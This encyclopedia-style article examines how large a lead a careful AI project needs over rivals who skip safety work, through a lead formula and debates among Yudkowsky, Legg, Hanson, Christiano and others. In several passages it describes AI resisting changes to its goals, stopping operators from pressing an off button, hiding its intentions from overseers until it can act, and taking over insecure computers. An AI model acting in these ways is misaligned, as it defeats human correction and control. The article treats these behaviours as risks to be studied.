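# How large a lead a friendly AI project needs over its rivals

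## Friendly AI, the intelligence explosion and the idea of a race

Friendly AI is an advanced artificial intelligence whose goals are reliably good for people. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most researchers today use "aligned AI" to mean much the same thing.

An old argument in the field holds that a careful AI project needs a head start over its rivals. Making an AI friendly takes work beyond making it intelligent, and a rival who does not care about the result can skip that work. The harder the extra work is, the longer the head start has to be. The argument concerns general AI (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

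### What Yudkowsky meant by friendly AI

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "friendly AI" to mean AI systems that can make real-world plans in pursuit of goals and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. The definition concerns behavior, so a friendly AI need not have anything like the human instinct for friendship. Because the definition also covers systems far above human level, Yudkowsky ruled out any safety method that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such a method would eventually fail as the AI became more capable.

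He asked for a high standard of caution and explained it with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious forecaster of the bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. Designers of friendly AI should be cautious in the engineer's way and assume that the system will pass from modest ability to superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any human's) within weeks or hours, and that they will get no chance to repair a serious mistake. This standard affects how large a head start a project needs, because a project that must get everything right the first time has more to finish before it switches its system on than one that can fix errors afterwards.

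Yudkowsky split the task into content (which decisions the AI should reach), acquisition (how it learns to reach them) and structure (what makes it seek to learn them). He thought only structure was specific to friendly AI. An AI powerful enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning, and its designers could direct that ability towards learning what people value. On this view, developing the AI's intelligence would also accomplish much of the safety work.

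Yudkowsky (2006) returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He uses "Friendly AI" to mean both the techniques for building a powerful AI with a chosen goal and the AI that results. Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a technical failure, the designers misunderstand their own code and the AI does not work as they believe. In a philosophical failure, the AI does what they intended, but they intended the wrong thing. For example, they might program it to install a political system that they wrongly believe will make people happy. Yudkowsky worried less about ignorance than about false confidence, because designers who know that they cannot yet build a friendly AI can hold off.

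### Why intelligence alone might not bring good values

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which formulated the thesis this way, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An AI could apply enormous skill of this kind to counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is therefore a reason not to count on a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out what is good and then do it.

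Bostrom allowed some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also considered a deeper objection. If there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them feels moved to act on them, then a superintelligence would presumably understand them and feel moved too. Bostrom replied that it might not understand them, because an agent could be superb at finding means to its ends and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts. This answer holds, but it relies on a rather narrow meaning of "intelligence".

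Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defended a more limited version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist both as mathematical idealizations and as physical machines. These claims concern what is possible, not how likely a particular way of building AI is to produce bad goals. To draw a conclusion about that likelihood, Bostrom's paper needs the further premise that a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build into an AI than a set of human-like values.

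That premise rests on the complexity of value. If the right goal were about as short to write down as "make diamonds", good AI might be easy to build, though bad AI would still be possible. According to LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a reference entry on a discussion forum, human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that captures them is long. The entry also describes the fragility of value, the idea that leaving out a small part can ruin the whole. For example, dialing nine digits of a friend's ten-digit phone number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to that friend. An AI that respected every human value except novelty might give people the same best experience forever.

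Yudkowsky limits the claim in a version of the entry, *Complexity of value*, that he edited with others. There it applies to an AI that must be complete when its programmers finish it and cannot learn more by observing people. The claim does not cover an AI that takes in large amounts of data about people. Today's language models train on such data, but whether they have learned human values from it is a question for experiment.

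A simple goal can go wrong in ways that early tests don't reveal. Suppose developers train an AI to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can succeed only by pleasing people, so every test looks fine. But it may have learned a goal that any smile-shaped pattern satisfies. Once powerful enough, it might tile the solar system with tiny smiley faces, as Yudkowsky (2004) suggested in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The developers would discover the fault only when they could no longer correct it. Yudkowsky later used the example against a proposal by Bill Hibbard, who disputed part of the criticism and had by then moved on to a design in which people's expressions of agreement help train the AI to recognize happiness.

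Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the AI's goal. The AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and should act where those wishes agree. The programmers would specify the procedure for finding the answer and leave the AI to find it.

### The intelligence explosion and the value of being first

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines would one day be intelligent enough to improve themselves. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues retell his idea that an improved machine would find and make further improvements, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good called this process the intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define it as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly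 to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter compares an intelligence explosion to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, where the outcome depended on how many further fissions each fission set off. Let k be the average number of further improvements that one improvement to an AI makes possible. One improvement then leads to kⁿ new ones in the nth round. If k is 0.9994, the chain dies out after about 1,700 improvements in total. If k is 1.0006, the number per round doubles about every 1,160 rounds and, in this model, keeps growing without limit. A tiny change in the AI can therefore turn a chain that would have died out into an explosion, and people watching from outside might get little warning. But the comparison does not establish what k is for real AI research, or that k would hold steady once the easy improvements had run out.

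As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and does a growing share of their research. Methods for aligning AI are still imperfect.

If an intelligence explosion is fast enough, the first project to set one off may settle the outcome for everyone. In 2001, Yudkowsky's default case was a single self-improving AI that quickly gains nearly absolute physical power over the world. The later chapter describes a "first-mover effect", in which the future depends mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some threshold of intelligence, such as the point where self-improvement becomes self-sustaining. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could pull so far ahead of the rest of the world, and the two debated this at length.

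A first-mover effect offers some hope because only one group has to succeed, and only once. If no single careless developer can do catastrophic damage, it is enough for most developers to behave well, but getting them to do so can take decades of campaigning. If any careless developer can destroy the world and friendly AIs cannot prevent it, all developers must behave well forever, which Yudkowsky considered hopeless. Under a first-mover effect, the one group must succeed on its first try, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard.

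A project that gives its AI a badly chosen goal may not get a second try. Bostrom explained why in the same paper as the orthogonality thesis. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so almost any final goal, good or badly chosen, gives a capable AI a reason to resist changes to that goal.

Governments could also enter a race for fear that a rival will build advanced AI first. The forum post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's account of a discussion with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point. He asked whether the United States might try to prevent the creation of advanced AI because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first.

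### Lead, corner-cutting project and alignment tax

In a race to build AI, a project's lead is the calendar time between when it reaches a given ability and when its nearest rival does. If one laboratory has a system that can do a certain job in January and its nearest rival has one in July, the lead is six months.

A corner-cutting project has the same ideas and computers as the careful project but skips the safety work. This is a demanding comparison, because a real careless rival may well be short of ideas or computers.

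The alignment tax is the extra time or money needed, or the performance lost, in building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Suppose a general AI takes 24 months to build without safety work and 30 months with it. The tax is six months, or a quarter of the original time. A rival that skips the safety work and starts four months later would still finish two months before the project that does it.

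Extra money may not shorten the additional time that a friendly AI project needs. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky expected that a sudden grant of a hundred million dollars would lead a thousand scientists to rewrite their grant proposals and result in a mess of false solutions. He thought that people able to make progress would need to start training years before anyone urgently needed them.

Seven years earlier, in 2001, Yudkowsky had predicted that even a project going flat out for superintelligence would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He therefore expected any speed advantage for an unfriendly project to be insignificant beside differences in funding and talent. He based the estimate on his own theory of how to build such a system, and it counted hours of labor, which do not necessarily translate into calendar time.

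He made an exception for a world with far more computing power than AI requires. Developers in that world could breed an AI by trial and selection instead of designing it by hand. Making it friendly could then become the largest part of their work, and a single project that "cheated" on friendliness would finish first. He wrote that humanity might survive if there were ten leading projects, but not if there were a hundred. Modern AI development, in which enormous computing runs adjust a system's internal numbers until it performs well, looks closer to this exception than to the hand-built AI he had in mind.

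His view of the difficulty changed soon afterwards. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realizing in late 2002 that his 1997 AI proposals would have led to disaster if anyone had carried them out. He also used to argue that if you delay development to work on safety, projects that care nothing for safety will beat you. He now thought that people who argued this way could vividly imagine losing to a rival but could not really imagine killing everyone by their own mistake. He warned that even the best available project could still build something lethal.

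Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied in the comments that the plan was risky in practice. He expected solving friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful general AI, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably not be first. He also thought that anyone who worked on friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness was the same problem as building general AI, with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable, rather than a separate module. Legg took this as support for his point, since it meant a small group would be attempting a harder problem with fewer methods. He preferred to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, whoever built it, because that AI would probably be the one that mattered.

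Another commenter suggested that a careful project should keep working on safety until the last moment at which it is still confident of beating its competitors. It would then need to know the smallest amount of safety research after which going full speed ahead gives a better expected result than continuing the research.

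## The argument and a formula for the margin

A careful project can keep working on safety only while it stays ahead of its rivals. The argument that it needs a lead, and a longer one when the safety work is harder, has five steps:

1. Developers can build general AI without the work of value specification, which means stating or training in what the AI should aim for, so that it gives good results even when it pursues its goals hard.
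2. Value specification takes extra time.
3. At least one rival will skip it.
4. The first general AI may settle the outcome for everyone.
5. A careful project therefore needs a lead at least as long as the safety work it still has to do when it could first build general AI.

The argument requires only that one careless rival be close behind, not that rivals be malicious or mostly careless. It also doesn't require value specification to be harder than building intelligence, because even a month of unfinished work on value specification is too much when the rival is a week away.

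The lead a project needs depends only on the work that remains at the end, so starting early can reduce it. On the forum LessWrong, someone asked how Yudkowsky's institute could compete when its rivals' methods were faster. One reply was that the institute could do the hard work long before anyone else had a reason to. The questioner saw no sign that this was happening.

The argument also assumes that one project must both solve the safety problem and build the AI. A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* suggested that if one group finished the theory of friendliness and another finished a general AI, they might be able to combine the two. Yudkowsky was not counting on this. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said that the other group would need to have worked with the same concern for safety from the start. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful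 AI of arbitrary construction into a friendly one.

### Calculating the required lead

Consider the date on which the leading project could first build general AI if it ignored safety. Let W be the safety work it still has to do on that date, measured in years at the ordinary pace of research. Let m be the speed-up of that work, for example from AI tools, so that the work takes W/m years. Once the project has its friendly AI, it needs a further time V to become secure against rivals. The nearest rival can build general AI L years after the leader could. The leader is safe from that rival if

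W/m + V ≤ L

The left side is the required margin. If W is two years and V is three months, the project needs a lead of 2.25 years without any speed-up (m = 1). If AI tools make the safety work four times as fast (m = 4), the work takes six months and the project needs a lead of nine months.

| Speed-up of safety work (m) | Lead needed if W = 2 years | Lead needed if W = 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 months | 51 months |
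| 2 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 15 months |
| 8 | 6 months | 9 months |

Doubling W adds two years to the required lead when m is 1, but only six months when m is 4. Harder safety work always requires a longer lead, though a large speed-up reduces the extra time needed. Each doubling of m saves half as much time as the previous one, and the required lead can't fall below V, which is three months here.

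By the same formula, the most safety work a project can finish with a lead of L is m(L − V). With a lead of nine months, this project could finish six months of work at the ordinary pace, or two years if m is 4. With a lead of three months, it could finish none, however good its tools were.

These numbers are only illustrations, and a real project would not know its own. Suppose W is equally likely to be one year or three. The average is still two years, but with m = 1 a lead of 2.25 years would be enough only half the time. To be sure of finishing, the project would need 3.25 years.

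V depends on what a friendly AI could do soon after its builders switch it on. In a comment on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, the economist James Miller quoted a passage from his book *Singularity Rising* in which he argued that the first nation to create an obedient "ultra-AI" would instantly be able to end its rivals' AI projects. That would make V close to zero. V would be longer if the AI first had to acquire computing power, or if its builders wanted to test it before letting it act.

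A long enough lead does not guarantee a good result, because the finished work may be wrong. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* quotes Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who imagined that the Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organization was then called, had finished its design and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that it was safe. He still put the chance of an outcome as bad as an unfriendly AI would cause at more than 90%, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. If he was even roughly right, the project would need more work than it had planned, and so a longer lead.

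### What an intelligence explosion changes

An intelligence explosion could make safety research very fast. If m were 1,000, two years of work would take less than a day. A project with such an AI may still need a lead, because its rival's research may speed up too.

Let R be the work that the rival still has to do when the leader could first build general AI, again in years at the ordinary pace, and let c be the speed-up of that work. The lead is then R/c, and the condition becomes

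W/m + V ≤ R/c

Suppose that R is 27 months, W is two years and V is three months. With no speed-up on either side, the leader finishes just in time. Now suppose that AI makes both projects' research four times as fast, while V stays at three months. The leader then needs nine months, but the rival arrives after six months and three weeks. If both sides get the same speed-up k, the leader finishes in time when W/k + V ≤ R/k, which is the same as W + kV ≤ R. An equal speed-up therefore hurts the leader unless V shrinks in proportion, in which case everything happens sooner and the leader is as well placed as before.

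Capability research may also gain more from AI help than safety research does. An AI can test thousands of changes to a program and keep those that make it faster or more accurate. Testing whether a change has given a system good values is harder, because a system with bad values may behave well until it is powerful. If the rival's work becomes eight times as fast and the leader's safety work only twice as fast, the leader needs 15 months for that work but has less than four.

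The leader also cannot safely use a superintelligence, the AI that could speed up safety research the most, until it has finished that research. Until then it must rely on weaker systems. One participant in the LessWrong debates thought that slow, poorly understood general AIs would not help with the theory of friendliness and would probably help little in putting it into practice. Another disagreed, because some advances in machine learning and probability theory should be useful for almost any kind of AI, and computer models of human ethical reasoning might make many designs safer.

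An intelligence explosion does help if the leader can use AI for safety research while the rival has nothing comparable. In the example, if m is 4 and c is 1, the leader needs nine months and has 27. For this to work, the leader must keep its AI from being stolen or copied, and the AI must become useful for safety research before it becomes dangerous. A commenter on *The genie knows but doesn't care* argued that if developers can build an AI that roughly cares about its users' intentions and does not improve itself too quickly, they can use it fairly safely to work out how to control better AIs, or eventually how to build a friendly one. Rapid improvement is also useful once the safety work is complete, because a friendly AI that grows powerful quickly shortens V.

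Karnofsky had a related reason to doubt the value of early work. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), he expected teams of people and computers to surpass human ability in any given field, including the study of intelligence, before a computer did so alone. He thought new tools had a good chance of making the institute's research moot before anyone built general AI. In terms of the formula, he expected m to become large and early work to do little to reduce W. But rivals would probably have the new tools too.

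### The forum debate from 2008 to 2013

Shane Legg predicted in 2008 that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful general AI, which in effect meant that no small, careful group would have the lead it needed. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that going faster is pointless unless the result will be good, and that a project that leaves out friendliness to save time is "just working for destruction". Yudkowsky compared the problem to a blank wall that a project either gets over or does not. A close rival does not make the problem any easier, and he thought that people could not see how hard it was until they stopped thinking about their rivals.

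Nesov and Yudkowsky treated W as a fixed amount that the problem requires, while Legg, who wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, treated it as something a project could choose. The researcher Carl Shulman took a position between them. He wrote that it is "not wrong" to argue for cutting some precautions because a rival is even more reckless, so long as the better chance of winning outweighs the worse expected result, but he warned that people go wrong when they use the argument in a biased way.

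In 2010, another LessWrong commenter put the choice in terms of probabilities. Here W means that the careful group wins the race to an AI powerful enough to protect humanity from later AIs, and no longer stands for safety work. G means that people can use the group's AI to achieve a good outcome. F is the strategy of working out a formal theory of friendliness first, and O is some other promising strategy. The group should choose the formal theory only if

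P(G|WF)P(W|F) > P(G|WO)P(W|O)

Each side multiplies the chance of winning with a strategy by the chance of a good outcome after winning that way. The commenter thought the formal strategy was many orders of magnitude less likely to win, and that the other strategy had more than a 1% chance of a good outcome if it won. Suppose the other strategy has a 10% chance of winning and then a 1% chance of a good outcome, or 0.1% overall. Even if the formal strategy guaranteed a good outcome after winning, it would need more than a 0.1% chance of winning to be the better choice.

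The disagreement was mostly about P(G|WO), the chance of a good outcome without a formal theory. A commenter reconstructing the institute's view said that this chance may be infinitesimal if the first AI takes off quickly and the winner takes all. The comparison's author replied that this would require errors so severe and so well hidden that they led to catastrophe more than 99% of the time, despite safeguards such as confinement and emergency stop buttons. Someone else answered that an AI pursuing a goal would prevent anyone from pressing the button.

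In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* (2013), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala accepted that the institute led in the theory of friendliness, since almost nobody else was working on it, but saw no reason to expect it to lead in building general AI. They argued that a team willing to use imperfect rules of thumb would have a decisive advantage over one that waited for a pure theory. They therefore wanted researchers to develop partial safety measures for the messy systems that others were likely to build first.

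They preferred a strategy with a 40% chance of achieving "40% safety" to one with a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. If 40% safety means a 40% chance of a good outcome, the first strategy succeeds 16% of the time and the second 10%. They allowed that the formal theory would be the right choice, even with poor odds, if a sudden takeoff were certain to follow soon after the first general AI and only a formally designed AI could stay friendly through it. But they did not think anyone knew this, and they warned that an intuitive estimate of 99% should usually be read as about 70%.

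Yudkowsky replied that a design which seems to have a 40% chance of working may have almost none. He imagined an AI that modifies itself a billion times, with a small independent chance each time of corrupting its goals. If that chance is one in a billion, the goals survive every change about 37% of the time. If it is one in a hundred million, they survive about once in 22,000 attempts. In his view, only people who hold themselves to a higher standard than "40% safety" would think hard enough to notice such a flaw.

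The calculation is correct if the errors are independent and permanent. It would not apply if the developers could detect a corrupted goal and restore the old one. Yudkowsky accepted that alarms might show developers that their approach was failing and should be abandoned, but he thought it suicidal to correct the fault and carry on as if the AI were back on track.

A defender of the post replied that the post had already granted Yudkowsky's point about systems going through an intelligence explosion, and that the question was whether an explosion had to come soon after the first general AI. If it did not, some people could keep the early systems under control while others finished an AI that would stay friendly. The safety work would then need to be finished before the first AI capable of rapid self-improvement, and a project might have years more than the formula suggests.

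### Friendliness as part of the design

Yudkowsky told Legg that friendliness is part of an AI's design rather than a separate module. If so, it may be wrong to treat value specification as extra work. A forum post about the institute's perceived lack of rigor quotes him as saying that most of what people need to know to build friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of general AI. A careless project would need much of that understanding too.

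According to Fox and Sotala, some people at the institute went further and said that their design would have a decisive advantage in implementation, because research on friendliness would settle basic questions about how to build general AI. They thought other groups would succeed only once computers were powerful enough for something close to brute force. On this view W might be zero, and the careful project might even finish first.

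Fox and Sotala doubted it, arguing that even a perfect theory would leave most of the practical work undone and that a real system would need compromises. Their example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal intelligent agent, which researchers had implemented only as toy programs. Their doubts look justified today, since modern AI did not come from a formal theory of friendliness and the careful project did not get the head start the institute's members had hoped for.

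Even with a complete theory, a careful project might be slower. One LessWrong commenter compared friendliness to web browser standards. These were available for years, but commercial pressure led companies to release browsers that did not follow them. Another commenter objected that programmers who understood friendliness would also understand that leaving it out was suicide. The first replied that a company could build an AI that served only its shareholders, which would not be suicide for the company, though it might be terrible for everyone else. A rival can therefore skip part of the work even if it understands the danger to itself.

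If safety has to be part of the design from the beginning, the required lead may be longer than it first appears. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the institute, compared friendly AI to safety-critical software such as an autopilot. A project that first builds an AI without designing it for safety may not be able to simply add safety during its lead, and may have to start again with a different design. W would then include the time it takes to rebuild the AI.

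Safety research could also shorten the lead. If it answers basic questions about how to build general AI, as the institute's members expected, rivals can use the answers to save effort. A careful project that publishes such research reduces W but may also reduce L.

### Hanson's case against a single winner

Robin Hanson disputed the fourth step, that the first general AI may settle the outcome. In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the best improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

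Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, decades before most people used them. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

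Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap grows when competitors have very different resources, when winning once makes it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks when information leaks, when shared standards make leaked information easier to use, and when firms need each other's products. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrialists did not get nearly as far ahead. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

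Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added another item, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thought this and the advantage from earlier wins together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Engelbart's tools helped people write software but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI that redesigns itself would improve the system doing the work. He also pointed out that an AI could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

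Engelbart's case is good evidence that having the right ideas early does not guarantee a large lead. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do research itself, since such an AI might generate many of the small insights that Engelbart needed other people for.

If Hanson is right, leaks shorten L, so a careful project is less likely to finish its safety work in time. But a careless rival that arrives first would have only one powerful system among many, and the careful project might still influence the outcome later. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues similarly that if AI is like electricity or cars, a country that falls behind can copy the technology and catch up, so it has little reason to neglect alignment in order to win. If winning does decide everything, it matters even more that the winner's AI is aligned. Either way, the race is a poor reason to skip the safety work. However,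 having many competitors does not protect against catastrophe if a single careless system can cause one.

### Christiano and gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does. In a 2018 essay, he predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

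Gradual progress would affect every part of the formula. Researchers could study systems almost as capable as the dangerous ones, so they would have less work left at the end and better tools for doing it. But the same systems would make money and attract investment, and more rivals would be close behind. A leader with slightly better AI than everyone else would also need longer to become secure against them.

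Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI with 95% of the technology of a later, transformative one should have at least a tenth of its effect. Yudkowsky saw no reason to think so. Chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work, but they do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it produced little power.

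Yudkowsky's most relevant example is an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing suspicious because it expects the operators to catch it. A slightly better AI, perhaps only two hours later, can hide everything and so has a reason to act. The operators would have had a nearly identical system to study but seen no sign of danger. Even if they did see one and stopped, Yudkowsky expected someone else to go ahead.

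Yudkowsky's counterexamples show that similar technology does not guarantee similar effects, but they do not show that AI will jump in the same way. He conceded that systems trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a modern AI's internal numbers step by step, follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution did.

If Yudkowsky is right about the jump, a rival only a few weeks behind might have an AI that is useless against the leader's. V would then be close to zero, and a short lead could be decisive. But the leader would need to have finished most of its safety work already, because earlier systems would have taught it little. If Christiano is right, V could be longer than L. In that case one project could not satisfy the formula alone, however much safety work it did, and the outcome would depend on whether its rivals did the work too.

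## Engineering comparisons and past forecasts

Nobody has finished a friendly AI, so nobody can measure how much longer it takes to build than a careless one. Estimates of the extra time are based on comparisons with other kinds of engineering and on the judgment of people who work on the problem.

### Yudkowsky's estimate of the extra time

In 2017, Yudkowsky estimated how much extra time a careful AI project needs in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, an entry he wrote for the reference website Arbital. He compared two projects with similar computing power and the same ideas about how to build general AI. One hurries where it can but is still careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success. The other takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky proposed that in the ordinary case the careful project needs at least 50% more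 serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is the time that adding people can't reduce, because some steps must wait for others.

If the corner-cutting project takes three years, the careful one needs at least 1.5 years more, or 4.5 in total. If the corner-cutting project takes ten years, the careful one needs at least 12, or 20% more, because two years is less than half of ten. The two-year limit applies whenever the corner-cutting project takes more than four years, so the claim is more modest than "50%" suggests.

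This extra time is W/m in the formula for the required lead. If the project takes another three months to become secure against rivals, it needs a lead of at least 21 months in the three-year case and 27 months in the ten-year case. Even with that lead, Yudkowsky's definition implies only that the chance of success is above one in four.

He wrote the entry for people who accepted the orthogonality thesis but still doubted that alignment would take much longer. He mainly argued that strong safety demands usually slow engineers down. A friendly AI must work the first time in conditions that nobody can test in advance, never fail catastrophically, and match complicated wishes in detail. He thought it normal for a project with any one of these requirements to take at least 50% longer.

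He also listed delays specific to AI. A careful project might avoid rented cloud computers for security, build a second AI to inspect the first, and have people approve every major action. It would also have to overengineer everything, because it could not know in advance which part would nearly fail. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, engineers could not have saved effort by strengthening only the rubber seals that failed.

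### What safety has cost in other fields

Yudkowsky's comparisons included space probes, NASA's flight software, the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, professional cryptography and nuclear power. He gave a guess for most of them. Better figures exist for some, but nearly all of those measure money or labor, while his proposition concerns time.

In ordinary software, making a program more reliable can add much more labor than calendar time. USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) sets out a cost model that researchers fitted to 161 projects. The model estimates that software whose failure would risk human life takes 54% more labor than similar software whose failure would be a slight inconvenience, but only about 15% more calendar time. The manual's example program of 100,000 lines would take about 28 months at the lowest level of reliability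 and about 32 at the highest. Most of the extra labor comes from increasing the team from 17 people to 23.

These figures support Yudkowsky's 50% for labor and contradict it for time. He could reply that more people can work in parallel on programming than on an unsolved research problem, and Soares later argued that some alignment research has to happen in series. The model's reliability scale also stops at "risk to human life", with no level for a failure that could kill everyone.

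Mathematical proof costs more. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, and its developers proved that its code does what its specification requires. According to *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), seL4 cost just under $400 per line, excluding one-off spending on tools. That was two to three times as much as Pistachio, a well-engineered kernel built in a similar university setting but without a proof. The seL4 proof needed more than 20 lines for every line of code.

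Much of this effort was needed because the project was the first of its kind, as a friendly AI would also be. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and that a repeat would take less than 10.

Yudkowsky said that NASA wrote almost error-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. *They Write the Right Stuff* (Fishman 1996) describes the team that wrote the space shuttle's flight software. Its 260 people spent $35 million a year on a program of 420,000 lines, or about $83 per line per year. The last 11 versions had 17 errors in total, while a commercial program of similar complexity would have had about 5,000. To change 6,366 lines so that the shuttle could navigate by satellite, the team worked from 2,500 pages of specifications. Fishman ranked the team among the country's most expensive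 software organizations per line, but he gave no commercial price that would confirm the factor of 100.

NASA's Mars '98 space probe project cut corners and lost both of its spacecraft in 1999. The orbiter entered the Martian atmosphere because the main contractor had supplied navigation data in English units instead of metric ones. The lander most likely crashed because its software registered the unfolding of its legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines. Together the two spacecraft had cost about $190 million, slightly less than the successful Pathfinder mission alone. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) concluded that the project was underfunded by at least 30%. If that means 30% of what it needed, a sound version would have cost at least 43% more, which is close to Yudkowsky's figure.

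Mars launch windows last about a month and come about 26 months apart, so a team that needs another six weeks of testing may have to wait more than two years. The assessment team advised waiting anyway. AI projects have no such windows, so six more weeks of testing would delay one by only six weeks.

Yudkowsky suggested that Soviet experience might show that a safe nuclear plant is harder to build than a coal plant, even without heavy regulation. Semenov's *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union* reported in 1983 that nuclear plants there cost up to twice as much to build as fossil-fuel plants. But this compares two different technologies, and it is a poor measure of the cost of strong safety. *The Soviet Nuclear Power Industry*, a chapter of a 1981 study for the US Congress, found relatively little concern about safety in Soviet nuclear policy, and a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986. American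 plants had stricter rules, but changes in safety regulations explained only some of their excess costs, according to research based on 50 years of construction data and described in MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S*.

Rockets and probes have another weakness as comparisons. A rocket that explodes is useless to the people who built it, so even a careless team must do most of the work of preventing explosions. A careless AI project also needs an AI that works, so the extra time in Yudkowsky's proposition comes only from work that the project can skip and still get a powerful AI. Cryptography is a better comparison because an amateur's encryption program may scramble and unscramble messages perfectly, and its author may notice nothing wrong until someone breaks it.

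### Why neural networks are different

Programmers wrote every line of the shuttle software and could check it against 40,000 pages of specifications. Developers of a neural network, the kind of system behind modern AI, choose its size, training data and training goal, but they don't write its internal rules, which form during training.

Some safety work could take much less effort for a neural network than it did for the shuttle. A change to the training data can alter the network's behavior everywhere, without anyone reviewing it line by line. Developers can also run the finished network millions of times before they release it, whereas NASA could not practice a landing on Mars.

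Other work becomes harder or impossible for an AI project. The seL4 team could prove its code correct because it had an exact specification, but nobody has one for human values. When the shuttle team found a rounding error in the program for the robot arm, it searched the rest of the code and found eight similar places, one of which could have cut off communication with the ground. Developers who find a fault in a neural network can't search it for the same mistake in this way. They may have to retrain it without knowing whether the new version has the same fault.

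Cost per line of code is therefore a poor way to estimate how much extra time a neural network would need. Preparing better training data might take a few weeks, while a guarantee about the network's goals might require a new kind of AI.

### Discoveries that could force a team to start again

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried in July 2017 to describe the delays more concretely. He later published the list as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagined a company called DeepAI that has built a capable general AI as fast as it reasonably could, mostly from large neural networks. The system is not yet dangerous, but if the company were reckless it could have the AI improving itself within a year. Soares then listed 17 things, labeled (a) to (q), that might make the team stop and rebuild large parts of it. They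 fall into roughly four groups:

- **The team cannot monitor the system.** It wants an alarm for certain kinds of reasoning, but the reasoning arises from many scattered parts. Collecting it in one place requires an extensive redesign.
- **The team cannot give it the intended goal.** The system learned from huge numbers of graded examples. The team now wants it to design a machine that builds things atom by atom, and nobody has a supply of half-successful machines to grade.
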